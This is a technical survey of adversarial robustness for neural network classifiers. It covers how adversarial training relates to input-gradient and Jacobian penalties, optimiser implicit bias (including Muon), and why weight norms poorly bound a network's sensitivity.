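average of [ L(f(x), y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q ].

In the theorem's objective, the classification loss L is computed only on clean inputs, and the attack does not use the label. Standard adversarial training has a single term, the classification loss at the attacked input. The theorem's objective is closer to TRADES, which adds to the clean loss a penalty on how far an attack can change the predicted probabilities. The objective also resembles adversarial logit pairing, which penalises the distance between clean and attacked logits but normally chooses the perturbation by attacking the cross-entropy.

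To see what standard adversarial training penalises, expand the cross-entropy loss to first order. Let p be the vector of predicted probabilities and e_y the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e_y, and the chain rule gives J(x)ᵀ(p − e_y) as the gradient with respect to the input. The largest first-order increase in the loss is then

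ε‖J(x)ᵀ(p − e_y)‖\*.

If j_k is the row of the Jacobian for class k and p_k is the probability the model gives that class, the vector inside the norm is the sum of p_k(j_k − j_y) over the wrong classes k. The model's current error fixes a single output direction and its weight, whereas an operator norm is a maximum over all directions. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) also notes that penalising the gradient of the loss regularises the model only along the difference between prediction and label.

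The loss gradient can point mostly towards one wrong class when a smaller perturbation would make the model predict another. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and the wrong classes B and C probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. Moving the input by one unit along the first coordinate raises B's logit by 1, moving it by one unit along the second raises C's logit by 5, and the correct class's logit stays constant. The Jacobian of the logits has a spectral norm of 5, attained along the second coordinate. The gradient of the loss is (0.09, 0.05), which has length 0.103 and points mostly towards B. But an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.90 is enough to make the model predict C, whereas making it predict B takes 2.30.

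With a budget of 1, one step along the gradient leaves the prediction correct. After the probabilities are recomputed, a second large step turns towards C and causes an error. So even in one linear region, a multi-step attack on the cross-entropy can find errors that the first-order penalty barely reflects. Roth and colleagues give a related reason why one-step training and input-gradient penalties protect poorly against iterative attacks. A single backward pass starts from an output direction fixed by the loss, so it generally misses the top singular vector.

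The gap between the two penalties grows as the model becomes more confident. Suppose A is again the Jacobian of a two-class model that assigns probability 0.8 to the correct class, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes none of the model's decisions.

| | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the Jacobian | 6.71 | 67.1 |
| ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient | 1.02 | 0.00005 |
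| Worst-case cross-entropy | 0.348 | 0.00016 |
| Penalty in the theorem's objective | 0.671λ | 6.71λ |

The worst-case loss here is exact for a model that is linear within the ball. It falls because no allowed perturbation changes the prediction, so greater confidence lowers the loss throughout the ball. Standard adversarial training therefore rewards this tenfold increase in the operator norm, while the theorem's objective penalises it. A small Jacobian does guarantee a small loss gradient, although the converse does not hold. The vector p − e_y is never longer than √2, so for an ℓ2 attack the first-order penalty is at most √2ε times the Jacobian's spectral norm.

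TRADES lies between the two. For a small budget and two classes, its penalty is about ½ · ε² · p₁p₂ · ‖j₁ − j₂‖\*², where p₁ and p₂ are the two class probabilities. This penalty is symmetric in the two labels, but it also shrinks as the model becomes confident.

### Adversarial training as an input-gradient penalty

Penalising the input gradient is older than adversarial examples. In 1991 Drucker and LeCun proposed double backpropagation, which penalises the ℓ2 size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, to improve generalisation. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) showed that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs adds, to first order, a penalty of ε/2 times the norm of this gradient, where the norm is dual to the attack's norm. ℓ2 attacks give double backpropagation, and the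 one-step ℓ∞ attack gives an ℓ1 penalty.

Finlay and colleagues proved the corresponding result for training on one-step attacks alone, where the penalty has weight ε and the error is of order ε². The penalty is an average over the training examples, so a few examples can still have very large gradients. They therefore added a separate penalty on the largest gradient norm in each batch, an estimate of the loss's Lipschitz constant.

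The way such penalties are computed makes the link even closer. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids differentiating the gradient a second time. Its training algorithm moves the input a small distance h along the normalised gradient, measures how much the loss rises, divides by h and squares the result. The measurement is itself a one-step attack of size h. Without the square, and with h and the penalty's weight both equal to ε, the clean loss cancels:

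L(x) + ε · [L(x + εd) − L(x)]/ε = L(x + εd),

where d is the attack direction. This is one-step adversarial training with no approximation left. The two methods differ only in how far from the training point they measure the slope.

Adversarial training can also penalise the input gradient without a hard limit on the size of the perturbation δ. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) instead subtracts a term h(δ) from the attacker's objective. To first order, the attacker then maximises ⟨g, δ⟩ − h(δ), where g is the input gradient. The maximum is the Fenchel conjugate of h, evaluated at g. For example, h(δ) = ‖δ‖₂²/(2c) gives the penalty c‖g‖₂²/2, so a squared gradient penalty corresponds to an attacker with a quadratic h.

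Other methods penalise the derivatives of the model's outputs, so the penalty does not fade as the model becomes more confident. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) penalises the ℓ1 norm of each output's gradient. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) derives a Jacobian penalty from the first-order expansion of adversarial training and optimises it directly, so its theory and training objective match.

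A common choice of norm for the Jacobian is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. (Roth and colleagues call it the sum of the singular values, which is a different norm.) The Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm and, for ten classes, at most √10 (about 3.2) times as large. Penalising it limits sensitivity in the worst direction, but also penalises sensitivity in directions where the network is already insensitive.

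Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, derive the sensitive directions from the forward pass alone. If z is the vector entering a ReLU layer, the layer's output equals (I − vvᵀ)z, where v is the negative part of z scaled to length 1. Their method maps each layer's v back to the input through the weight matrices, which gives one direction per hidden layer, and penalises the network's response along these directions. The matrix I − vvᵀ reproduces the layer's output at z, but it is not the layer's derivative when several units are inactive, because it removes only one direction while the derivative removes one for each inactive unit. On the MNIST digits, the method matched multi-step adversarial training only at small budgets.

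### From the Jacobian back to the weights

These penalties depend on the weights only through the Jacobian and, for the cross-entropy, the predicted probabilities. None of them contains a weight norm. Training still has to change individual weight matrices to lower them, and the chain rule relates those matrices to the Jacobian.

Write the Jacobian as J = C·W·B, where W is one layer's weight matrix, B the product of everything before it and C the product of everything after it. If u and v are the top singular vectors of J, its spectral norm is uᵀCWBv, and the gradient of that norm with respect to W is

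(Cᵀu)(Bv)ᵀ.

Here Bv is the worst perturbation when it reaches the layer, and Cᵀu measures how strongly each of the layer's outputs affects the output direction u. The gradient of Yoshida and Miyato's global penalty has the same rank-one form, but it is built from the top singular vectors of W itself.

Suppose two layers have three units each, all active, and each weight matrix only rescales the three coordinates. The first matrix multiplies them by 4, 2 and 0.2, and the second by 0.2, 2 and 4. The Jacobian therefore multiplies them by 0.8, 4 and 0.8, so its spectral norm is 4, set by the middle coordinate. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the Jacobian's norm lowers both middle factors from 2 to 1.8 and the norm from 4 to 3.24, but both weight matrices still have a spectral norm of 4. A step on the global penalty would shrink the two factors of 4 and leave the Jacobian's norm at 4.

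A network can also lower the Jacobian's norm by realigning its layers. If two layers both multiply the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, the Jacobian's norm is 9. Swapping the columns of the second matrix lowers the norm to 3, because the second layer now multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 3. Both matrices keep the same singular values, so the product bound remains 9. Johnson and Rim note that the bound is tight only when the dominant singular directions of successive layers line up, which they generally do not.

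Switching a unit off removes one term from the Jacobian. Johnson and Rim write this term as the outer product of the unit's effect on the logits and its gradient with respect to the input. In the aligned network above, lowering the first hidden unit's bias is enough to switch it off, which reduces the Jacobian's norm from 9 to 1. But if two units have large effects that cancel, switching one off raises the norm.

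Within a linear region, a small enough change to any weight or bias leaves the same units active, and the Jacobian does not depend on the biases. The penalty's gradient therefore does not directly push units to switch on or off, and they switch only as a side effect of other updates. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) found that an input-gradient penalty failed with ReLU but worked with smooth activations, whose slopes change gradually.

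Lowering the Jacobian at the data can even require larger weights. Consider a network with one input and one output, and training points at 0 and 1 with targets 0 and 1. The function f(x) = x fits both points with a slope of 1, and a network can compute it near the data with a product bound of 1. Another network computes

10 · max(0, x − 0.45) − 10 · max(0, x − 0.55),

which is 0 up to 0.45, rises steeply to 1 at 0.55 and stays there. It fits both points too, and its Jacobian at each of them is zero. With a budget of 0.4, each ball lies in one linear region and no attack changes the output at all, so the penalty in the theorem is 0, compared with 0.4λ for the straight line. The steep section has a slope of 10, however, so the product bound must be at least 10. Roth and colleagues describe the ideal robust classifier in similar terms, as nearly constant around each class with sharp transitions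 in between. In this example their objective prefers the network with the larger weight norms.

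## Which weights does the optimiser choose under adversarial training?

In a deep network, the adversarial loss is the same for small weight matrices and larger ones that compute the same function, but the training algorithm can still favour the small ones. For linear models, theorems identify exactly which weights gradient descent favours. For deep networks, they only narrow the possibilities.

### The robust max-margin direction

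If some linear classifier can separate the training data under every allowed perturbation, gradient descent makes the weight vector w grow without limit, so the theorems describe the direction of w.

For an ℓ∞ budget ε, the limiting direction solves the robust max-margin problem. Among vectors w with an ℓ2 length of 1, it has the largest value of

(smallest yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ over the training examples) − ε‖w‖₁.

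An equivalent problem fixes the margin and looks for the shortest vector:

minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every example i.

The solutions to the two problems differ only in length, because multiplying w by a positive constant multiplies its robust margin by the same constant. If γ is the largest robust margin of any unit vector, the shortest vector in the second problem has length 1/γ. Solving either problem is in effect training a support vector machine on every allowed perturbation of every example.

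The first section stated this result as minimising ‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁ over vectors whose unperturbed margins are at least 1. If the smallest unperturbed margin of w is 1, its robust margin is 1 − ε‖w‖₁, which by the definition of γ cannot exceed γ‖w‖₂. Rearranging gives ‖w‖₂ + (ε/γ)‖w‖₁ ≥ 1/γ, with equality only in the best direction, so λ = ε/γ. As ε approaches the largest budget that still allows separation, γ falls to zero and the ℓ1 norm dominates.

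### Two training points

Feng and Paudice analyse a dataset of two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/4. Without perturbations, the shortest weight vector that gives both points a margin of at least 1 is (1.6, 0.8), so gradient descent in ordinary training tends to the direction (2, 1)/√5.

In adversarial training, the worst perturbation against a classifier with positive weights subtracts 1/4 from both coordinates of each point, which moves the points to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). A positive weight on the second coordinate no longer helps with the first point, so the shortest weight vector with margin at least 1 on both points is (4, 0), and the limiting direction is (1, 0). The ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm falls from 3/√5 (about 1.34) to 1. For a perturbation budget ε below 1/4, the limiting direction is proportional to (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε), so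 the second weight shrinks steadily as ε grows and reaches zero at ε = 1/4.

The weights grow faster in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because the attack shrinks the margins and so keeps the loss gradient large for longer. After many steps t, the weight vector is approximately ln t times the shortest vector. Its ℓ2 norm is about 4 ln t in adversarial training and 1.8 ln t in ordinary training. Its ℓ1 norm is also larger in adversarial training, at about 4 ln t compared with 2.4 ln t. Adversarial training lowers the ℓ1 norm only relative to the ℓ2 norm or the margin.

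### How quickly the direction settles

The original convergence proof for ℓ∞ attacks, by Li and colleagues, requires a step size that shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of features. It bounds the error in the direction by a multiple of 1/√(ln t). Feng and Paudice prove convergence for any constant step size and improve the bound to a multiple of ln ln t / ln t. They also show that the two-point dataset attains this rate, so no better general bound is possible.

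The example shows why convergence is so slow. Once training is under way, both perturbed points push the first weight up, and it grows like 4 ln t. Only the second point pushes the second weight up, and that push fades as the point's margin grows, so the second weight grows without limit but only like 4 ln ln t. The ratio of the second weight to the first tends to 0.5 under ordinary training and to 0 under adversarial training. Under adversarial training the ratio shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, which is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion. A training run of realistic length would therefore stop well short of the limiting direction.

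For a linear model under an ℓ2 attack, the attack's dual norm and gradient descent's norm are both ℓ2, so the weights converge to the same direction as in ordinary training, and adversarial training changes only the speed. Li and colleagues prove that, with a budget chosen to suit the number of steps T, the error in the direction falls roughly as 1/√T, compared with 1/ln T for ordinary training. The preference for a small norm relative to the margin is therefore fully present without the attack.

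These convergence rates hold for a fixed dataset, and the constants can be very large. For any number of steps T above a threshold, Feng and Paudice construct a single training example on which the adversarial loss at step T is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. The example has one coordinate of 2 and about 16T⁴ tiny coordinates, each smaller than the budget. The best direction gives the tiny coordinates zero weight, but the ℓ1 norm has a kink at zero, so gradient descent keeps moving their weights back and forth across it. Each of these weights adds little to ‖w‖₁, but together they can outweigh the progress on the large coordinate. If training continues indefinitely, the loss converges to zero but rises infinitely often along the way.

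### Getting the same norm without adversarial training

A different optimiser can directly favour the dual norm of the attack. Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size, and the norm used to measure that size determines the algorithm. The ℓ2 norm gives gradient descent. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and the ℓ∞ norm gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

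Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, combined two known results about linear models on separable data. Ordinary training by steepest descent tends towards the classifier with the largest margin relative to the norm that defines the algorithm. The classifier that withstands the largest perturbation is the one whose weights, for a given margin, are smallest in the dual of the norm used to measure the perturbation. Coordinate descent therefore gives the greatest possible robustness to ℓ∞ attacks on the training points, gradient descent to ℓ2 attacks, and sign descent to ℓ1 attacks.

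The two-point dataset shows all three cases. In both points the first coordinate is at least as large as the second, and in one it is strictly larger. Coordinate descent therefore changes only the first weight, and from the first step its weight vector points in the direction that adversarial training approaches slowly. Sign descent raises both weights equally. The last three columns of this table give the largest perturbation size that each limiting classifier withstands on both points.

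| Training | Direction | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 0.417 | 0.559 | 0.625 |
| Coordinate descent, or adversarial gradient descent with ε = 1/4 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.530 | 0.75 |

Faghri and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with more features than examples. For each attack, the matching optimiser found a maximally robust classifier, and so did training with a very weak explicit penalty on the matching norm. The differences between optimisers grew as the number of features per example increased. Adversarial training found the same classifier only when its budget equalled the largest perturbation that any linear classifier could withstand, which is usually unknown in advance.

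The way a model is parameterised also affects which norm the optimiser favours, even when the data, the loss and the set of available functions stay the same. For example, a two-layer convolutional network without activation functions computes a linear function of its input, but Faghri and colleagues show that gradient descent on its two layers favours a small ℓ1 norm of the Fourier coefficients of w. This makes the network robust to perturbations whose size is limited at every frequency.

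Their results on real images were less encouraging for norm penalties. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, they varied the strength of TRADES's robustness penalty. A vanishingly small penalty was best in the linear experiments, but in the deep network robust accuracy fell as the penalty weakened. They suggest that larger models and longer training might close this gap.

In ordinary training of deep networks, the choice of optimiser has some effect on robustness. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam and RMSProp, which rescale the step for each weight separately. On seven datasets, the three gave similar accuracy on clean inputs, but the SGD networks had smaller estimated Lipschitz constants and were more accurate under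 random noise and under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Without their memory of past gradients, Adam and RMSProp reduce to sign descent, which does worse than gradient descent against both kinds of attack in the two-point example. The match is suggestive, but a deep network differs in many other ways from a linear model trained on two data points.

### Deep homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by k multiplies its output by a fixed power of k. ReLU networks without biases or skip connections are homogeneous. Once such a network fits the training data, its weights can also grow without limit, so the analysis again concerns the direction of the full weight vector θ.

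For ordinary training, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, cover steepest descent with infinitely small steps. For gradient descent, they show that any limiting direction belongs to a stationary point of the problem

minimise ‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every example i.

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. Other forms of steepest descent use their own norm in place of the ℓ2 norm. For adversarial training, Lv and Zhu (2022) and Lyu and Zhu (2025) gave stationarity results in which the constraints apply to perturbed margins. Feng and Paudice note that both analyses need very small step sizes.

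Stationarity does restrict the weight matrices. Multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged. At a stationary point, no such rescaling can reduce ‖θ‖₂² to first order, so each unit's incoming and outgoing weights must have the same ℓ2 norm. This rules out the first section's two-layer network with weights of 100 and 0.01, and rebalancing its units gives the equivalent network of identity matrices. Gradient descent can therefore select smaller weight matrices among those with the same adversarial loss. But the argument applies equally to ordinary training, so it is no reason to expect adversarial training in particular to produce smaller matrices.

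The problem can have many stationary points, and the theorems do not identify which one training approaches. Tsilivis and colleagues cite Vardi and colleagues, who found cases of the ordinary problem where a stationary point is not even a local minimum, so a small change to the weights could shrink them further while keeping every margin at least 1.

The problem also uses the Frobenius norm rather than the spectral norm, since ‖θ‖₂² is the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms. A layer with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the same Frobenius norm as one with singular values 2, 0, 0 and 0, but half the spectral norm. A small ‖θ‖₂ therefore limits the spectral norms without minimising them.

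### An optimiser that controls the spectral norm

Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, acts on the singular values of its updates. For each weight matrix, it accumulates recent gradients into a matrix M and replaces every nonzero singular value of M with approximately 1. The resulting update U has a spectral norm of about 1, however large the gradient was. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the new weights are

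(1 − ηλ)W − ηU.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove a ceiling on each layer's spectral norm. In each step, weight decay multiplies the norm by 1 − ηλ and the update adds at most η. If the norm is above 1/λ, decay removes more than the update can add, so the norm falls. The norm therefore never exceeds 1/λ unless it started higher, but without weight decay there is no ceiling.

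Their experiments used λ = 0.0005, which gives a ceiling of 2,000 per layer, or about 2,200 after allowing for errors in computing U. A bound this large guarantees almost nothing. Even for a network with a single layer, an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image could change the difference between two class scores by up to

√2 × √3,072 × (8/255) × 2,000 ≈ 4,900.

A second layer at the ceiling would raise this to almost ten million. Yan and colleagues describe the theorem as a statement about stability, not a usable robustness certificate.

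The ceiling also does not appear to have influenced training. Yan and colleagues tracked the spectral norms of three networks under SGD, Muon and AdamW (a version of Adam with separate weight decay). The largest spectral norm of any layer stayed between about 1 and 55 in all nine combinations. For the vision transformers, the learning rate limited the norms much more tightly than the ceiling did. The rate started at 0.001 and fell tenfold after each third of training, so Muon's updates could add at most about 15 to any layer's norm over roughly 39,000 steps, with or without weight decay.

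The measured norms do not correspond to robustness either. SGD has no comparable ceiling, yet it often produced the smallest norms. On PreActResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, AdamW produced the smallest norms and the lowest robust accuracy. Yan and colleagues suggest that the balance of the singular values matters more than their size. On that network, the average ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value stayed at about 5 for Muon, was similar for SGD, and rose to about 50 for AdamW. This is a correlation across three optimisers on one architecture.

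### Robust accuracy with Muon

The main experiments used AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD for both training and testing. In the table below, the first three result columns come from networks trained and tested on ℓ∞ attacks. The last three come from networks trained on a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. In those columns, an image counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. All figures are percentages from the best checkpoint. The first five networks used CIFAR-10 and the last used ImageNet, a much larger image dataset.

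| Network | SGD, ℓ∞ | AdamW, ℓ∞ | Muon, ℓ∞ | SGD, all | AdamW, all | Muon, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 40.4 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1 | 42.5 | 46.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 37.9 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1 | 42.6 | 46.6 | 36.5 | 34.7 | 39.2 |
| ViT-B | 31.0 | 12.1 | 30.4 | 29.6 | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| ViT-L | 34.3 | 12.9 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 11.2 | 28.2 |
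| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | – | – | – | 20.2 | 2.5 | 16.2 |

Muon did best on the two wide convolutional networks, and SGD did best on the other four. AdamW's results on the vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L, are close to failed training, with accuracy below 20% even on clean images after ℓ∞ training, so they are weak evidence of how weight norms affect a working network. The ImageNet comparison used 2,000 validation images, and Yan and colleagues think that Muon needed more tuning there.

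Muon improved robustness to some types of attack but not others, whereas a general reduction in sensitivity should help against all of them. With ℓ∞ training, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with Muon was 2.6 percentage points more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than one trained with SGD, but 3.1 points less robust to ℓ1 attacks.

Some of the comparisons also depend on the choice of checkpoint. Yan and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best ℓ∞ robustness, even for networks trained against other attacks. After ℓ2 training on WideResNet-34-10, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks at the chosen checkpoints was 68.2% with Muon and 54.0% with SGD, but by the end of training the gap had narrowed to 68.6% versus 62.3%. Muon did not prevent robust overfitting. With ℓ∞ training on ViT-B, robust accuracy with Muon fell from 30.4% at the best checkpoint to 19.9% at the last, a larger drop than with SGD.

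Yan and colleagues also report AutoAttack results for WideResNet-34-10, but these match the single-attack figures to the second decimal place for all three optimisers. The full AutoAttack ensemble normally finds at least a few more errors than a single attack, so these results are weak evidence that a separate test was run.

They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the weights before computing each update. A WideResNet-34-10 trained this way was more robust to the three attacks combined than one trained with Muon (40.6% compared with 37.9%). The method needs a second backward pass per update, and in one comparison training took 12% longer.

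### Does Muon favour small spectral norms?

An optimiser can favour a norm without limiting how large it gets. If Muon set every nonzero singular value of its update to exactly 1, it would be steepest descent under the spectral norm. Earlier work proved that, for linear classifiers with a weight matrix, this idealised version converges to the largest margin relative to the spectral norm. Gradient descent does the same for the Frobenius norm.

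Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that practical Muon can lose this preference. It divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant, typically 10⁻⁷, and then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. As the loss approaches zero, the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, so the division no longer scales it to a standard size. Near zero, the polynomial multiplies every singular value by almost the same factor, about 3.4 per application, or 485 after five. For example, a singular value of 10⁻⁶ becomes about 0.0005. The update is then nearly proportional to the gradient, and for small enough step sizes Muon tends to the same Frobenius max-margin direction as gradient descent.

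Without the constant, the limit can match neither norm's preferred direction. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a single training example, the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The Frobenius direction has diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and the spectral direction has equal weights. One application of a simpler cubic polynomial gives a ratio of 1.57. After five applications, the ratio is within 0.01% of 1, so here the limit departs only negligibly from the spectral direction. Matrices with much smaller singular values need more applications. Wu and colleagues show that the spectral preference returns if the number of applications grows logarithmically during training.

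Yan and colleagues' algorithm uses the cubic polynomial and no constant, so it is closest to this last case. But the theorems concern linear models in ordinary training without weight decay, and the Frobenius result depends on gradients far smaller than those in a typical adversarial training run. The theorems show that Muon's near-orthogonal updates are not enough to establish a spectral preference in the adversarial experiments, but they do not show that it lacked one.

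## How much does a weight norm say about a network's sensitivity?

Weight norms are a poor guide to the sensitivity of an ordinary network, but a reliable one in architectures that make the product bound tight. Liang and Huang describe the usual argument for keeping the norms small. In this argument, large layer norms give the network a large global Lipschitz constant, a large global constant implies a large local constant near the data, and a large local constant means that the output changes sharply enough around an input to change the prediction. Liang and Huang dispute the first two steps. The third holds only if the sensitivity is large relative to the margin.

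### From layer norms to the global constant

The first section's two-layer network, with a product bound of 10,000 and a true norm of 1, is a counterexample to the first step.

Liang and Huang prove a more extreme version, in which a ReLU network has arbitrarily large norms in every layer and a Lipschitz constant of zero. Their proof uses diagonal matrices, which multiply each coordinate by its own factor. In two successive layers, every coordinate has a factor of zero in at least one layer. For example, the factors could be 100 and 0 in the first layer and 0 and 100 in the second. The output is therefore always zero. A constant output is useless for classification, but the first section's network avoids this problem because it returns positive inputs unchanged.

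The bound is also loose when the dominant directions of successive layers do not line up, which *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) calls misalignment. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimated the effect of misalignment in an idealised case where each weight matrix has one dominant singular value. A perturbation then leaves one layer along a unit vector u, and the next layer responds only to the component of u along another unit vector v. That component is 1 when u and v are perfectly aligned.

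If u and v are independent random directions in high dimensions, the component is at most about 1/π, which occurs when the ReLUs between the layers pass exactly the coordinates in which u and v have the same sign. A network with five linear layers has four ReLU layers between them, so its product bound would be about π⁴, or 97, times too large. Virmaux and Scaman caution that in real networks the singular vectors of different layers are not independent, and the smaller singular values may not be negligible.

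The bound also does not account for the shape of the activation function. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the bound holds for any activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1, whereas the slope of a ReLU is between 0 and 1. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). Both of its weight matrices have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2, but its slope never exceeds 1. With absolute values in place of the ReLUs, the same weights give |x| − |x − 1|, which has a slope of 2 between 0 and 1.

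Using too large a Lipschitz constant for the activation loosens the bound further. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, where some earlier work had used 1. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 makes the product bound 4¹⁰, or about a million, times larger.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bound a network's Lipschitz constant from above by the product of its layers' operator norms and from below by the largest Jacobian norm over a finite sample of inputs. If training changes only the upper bound, the constant itself may not have changed.

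### From the global constant to the data

Even if the global Lipschitz constant itself is large, a network may still be robust, because an attacker can only change a real input by up to ε. Liang and Huang prove that a network can have perfect robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant if any two points from different classes are more than 2ε apart.

Under this assumption, the ε-balls around points of different classes don't touch, so we can define a function that equals k on every ball around a point of class k. This function is continuous on the balls, so the universal approximation theorem guarantees a network that stays within 0.1 of it there. Rounding the network's output to the nearest label gives the right class throughout every ball.

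The proof makes the global constant large by adding two regions outside the range of valid pixel values, separated by a tiny gap, with target outputs of −1.1 and 0.1. The network's output must rise by at least 1 across the gap, so its slope there grows without limit as the gap narrows. Robust accuracy stays perfect because no allowed perturbation reaches the gap. The steep part can also lie between the classes, as in the earlier one-dimensional network, which has a slope of 10 midway between its two training points.

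The separation assumption is plausible for images. Liang and Huang cite Yang and colleagues, who found that the CIFAR-10 training and test sets satisfy it for perturbation budgets much larger than the usual ones. But the theorem only proves that a suitable network exists. It does not limit the network's size or show how to train it.

Liang and Huang also argue that a small global Lipschitz constant can reduce accuracy, because no 1-Lipschitz function fits 1/x well between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4 in magnitude. This limits regression, but a classifier doesn't have to match particular values. For any boundary between two classes, the signed distance to the boundary is a 1-Lipschitz score that gives the same decisions. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers designed to have this property. A global constant of 1 is therefore compatible in principle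 with any two-class boundary, although a particular architecture may be unable to represent it.

### From sensitivity to changed predictions

With several classes, the margin is the lead of the highest score over the runner-up, and a prediction changes only when a perturbation uses up this lead. Suppose the scores have a Lipschitz constant L for ℓ2 perturbations. A perturbation δ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖₂, and the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 times as much. Brau and colleagues give the resulting guarantee, which is that the prediction cannot change while

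‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 3 and L = 2, the guaranteed radius is 1.06. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 100 reduces the margin to 0.03 and L to 0.02. The radius and every prediction stay the same, but the last layer's norm is 100 times smaller. Training can therefore lower a penalty on the weight norms without making the network more robust.

A large margin alone isn't good evidence of robustness either. Brau and colleagues point out that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin at an input than a Lipschitz-bounded network and still change its prediction under a much smaller perturbation.

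### Weights before batch normalisation

In a network with batch normalisation, even the scores can stay the same when a weight norm changes. During training, a batch normalisation layer subtracts each feature's mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying all the weights just before it by 10 makes the mean and standard deviation 10 times larger too, so the division cancels the factor and the output stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

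After training, batch normalisation normally uses a fixed mean and standard deviation for each feature, which makes it an affine map. Its norm is the largest value of |γ|/σ, where σ is a feature's standard deviation and γ is a learned scale. If the preceding weights are ten times smaller, σ is too, and the layer's norm is ten times larger. A valid product bound has to include the norms of the batch normalisation layers. Liang and Huang found that these norms sometimes grew very large when a penalty reduced the norms of the other layers, which suggests that they were offsetting the reduction.

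### Orthogonal weights and exponential sensitivity

Controlling the weight matrices does not control the sensitivity if the normalisation statistics come from the perturbed input. Soleymani and Daneshmand's theorem holds even when every weight matrix is orthogonal and so preserves all lengths. Each layer in their main construction uses an orthogonal matrix to mix the columns of the input matrix, then rescales every column to length 1. There is no activation function, so any growth must come from the rescaling. They extend the result to networks with mean subtraction and ReLUs.

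The mechanism depends on rank, the number of independent directions among a matrix's columns. For example, a matrix with columns (1, 0) and (1, 0) has rank 1, while a nearby matrix with columns (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) has rank 2. Suppose each layer applies a 40-degree rotation, which replaces columns a and b with 0.77a + 0.64b and 0.77b − 0.64a, and then rescales the result.

For the rank-1 matrix, both new columns still point along (1, 0), so rescaling restores the original matrix. For its neighbour, the subtraction removes most of what its two columns have in common and leaves (0.123, −0.014). Rescaling stretches this eightfold, to (0.994, −0.114). The distance between the two matrices grows from 0.014 to 0.114 after one layer, 0.63 after two and 1.49 after three.

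The general proof uses the same separation. Mixing and rescaling columns cannot raise a matrix's rank, so a rank-deficient input stays rank-deficient through every layer. With suitable orthogonal matrices, the columns of a nearby full-rank input move apart until they are nearly perpendicular. That input is then at least a fixed distance from every rank-deficient matrix. With m layers, the initial distance between the two inputs can be exponentially small in m. Soleymani and Daneshmand also add a linear classifier and show that a perturbation this small can flip a decision whose margin does not shrink with depth.

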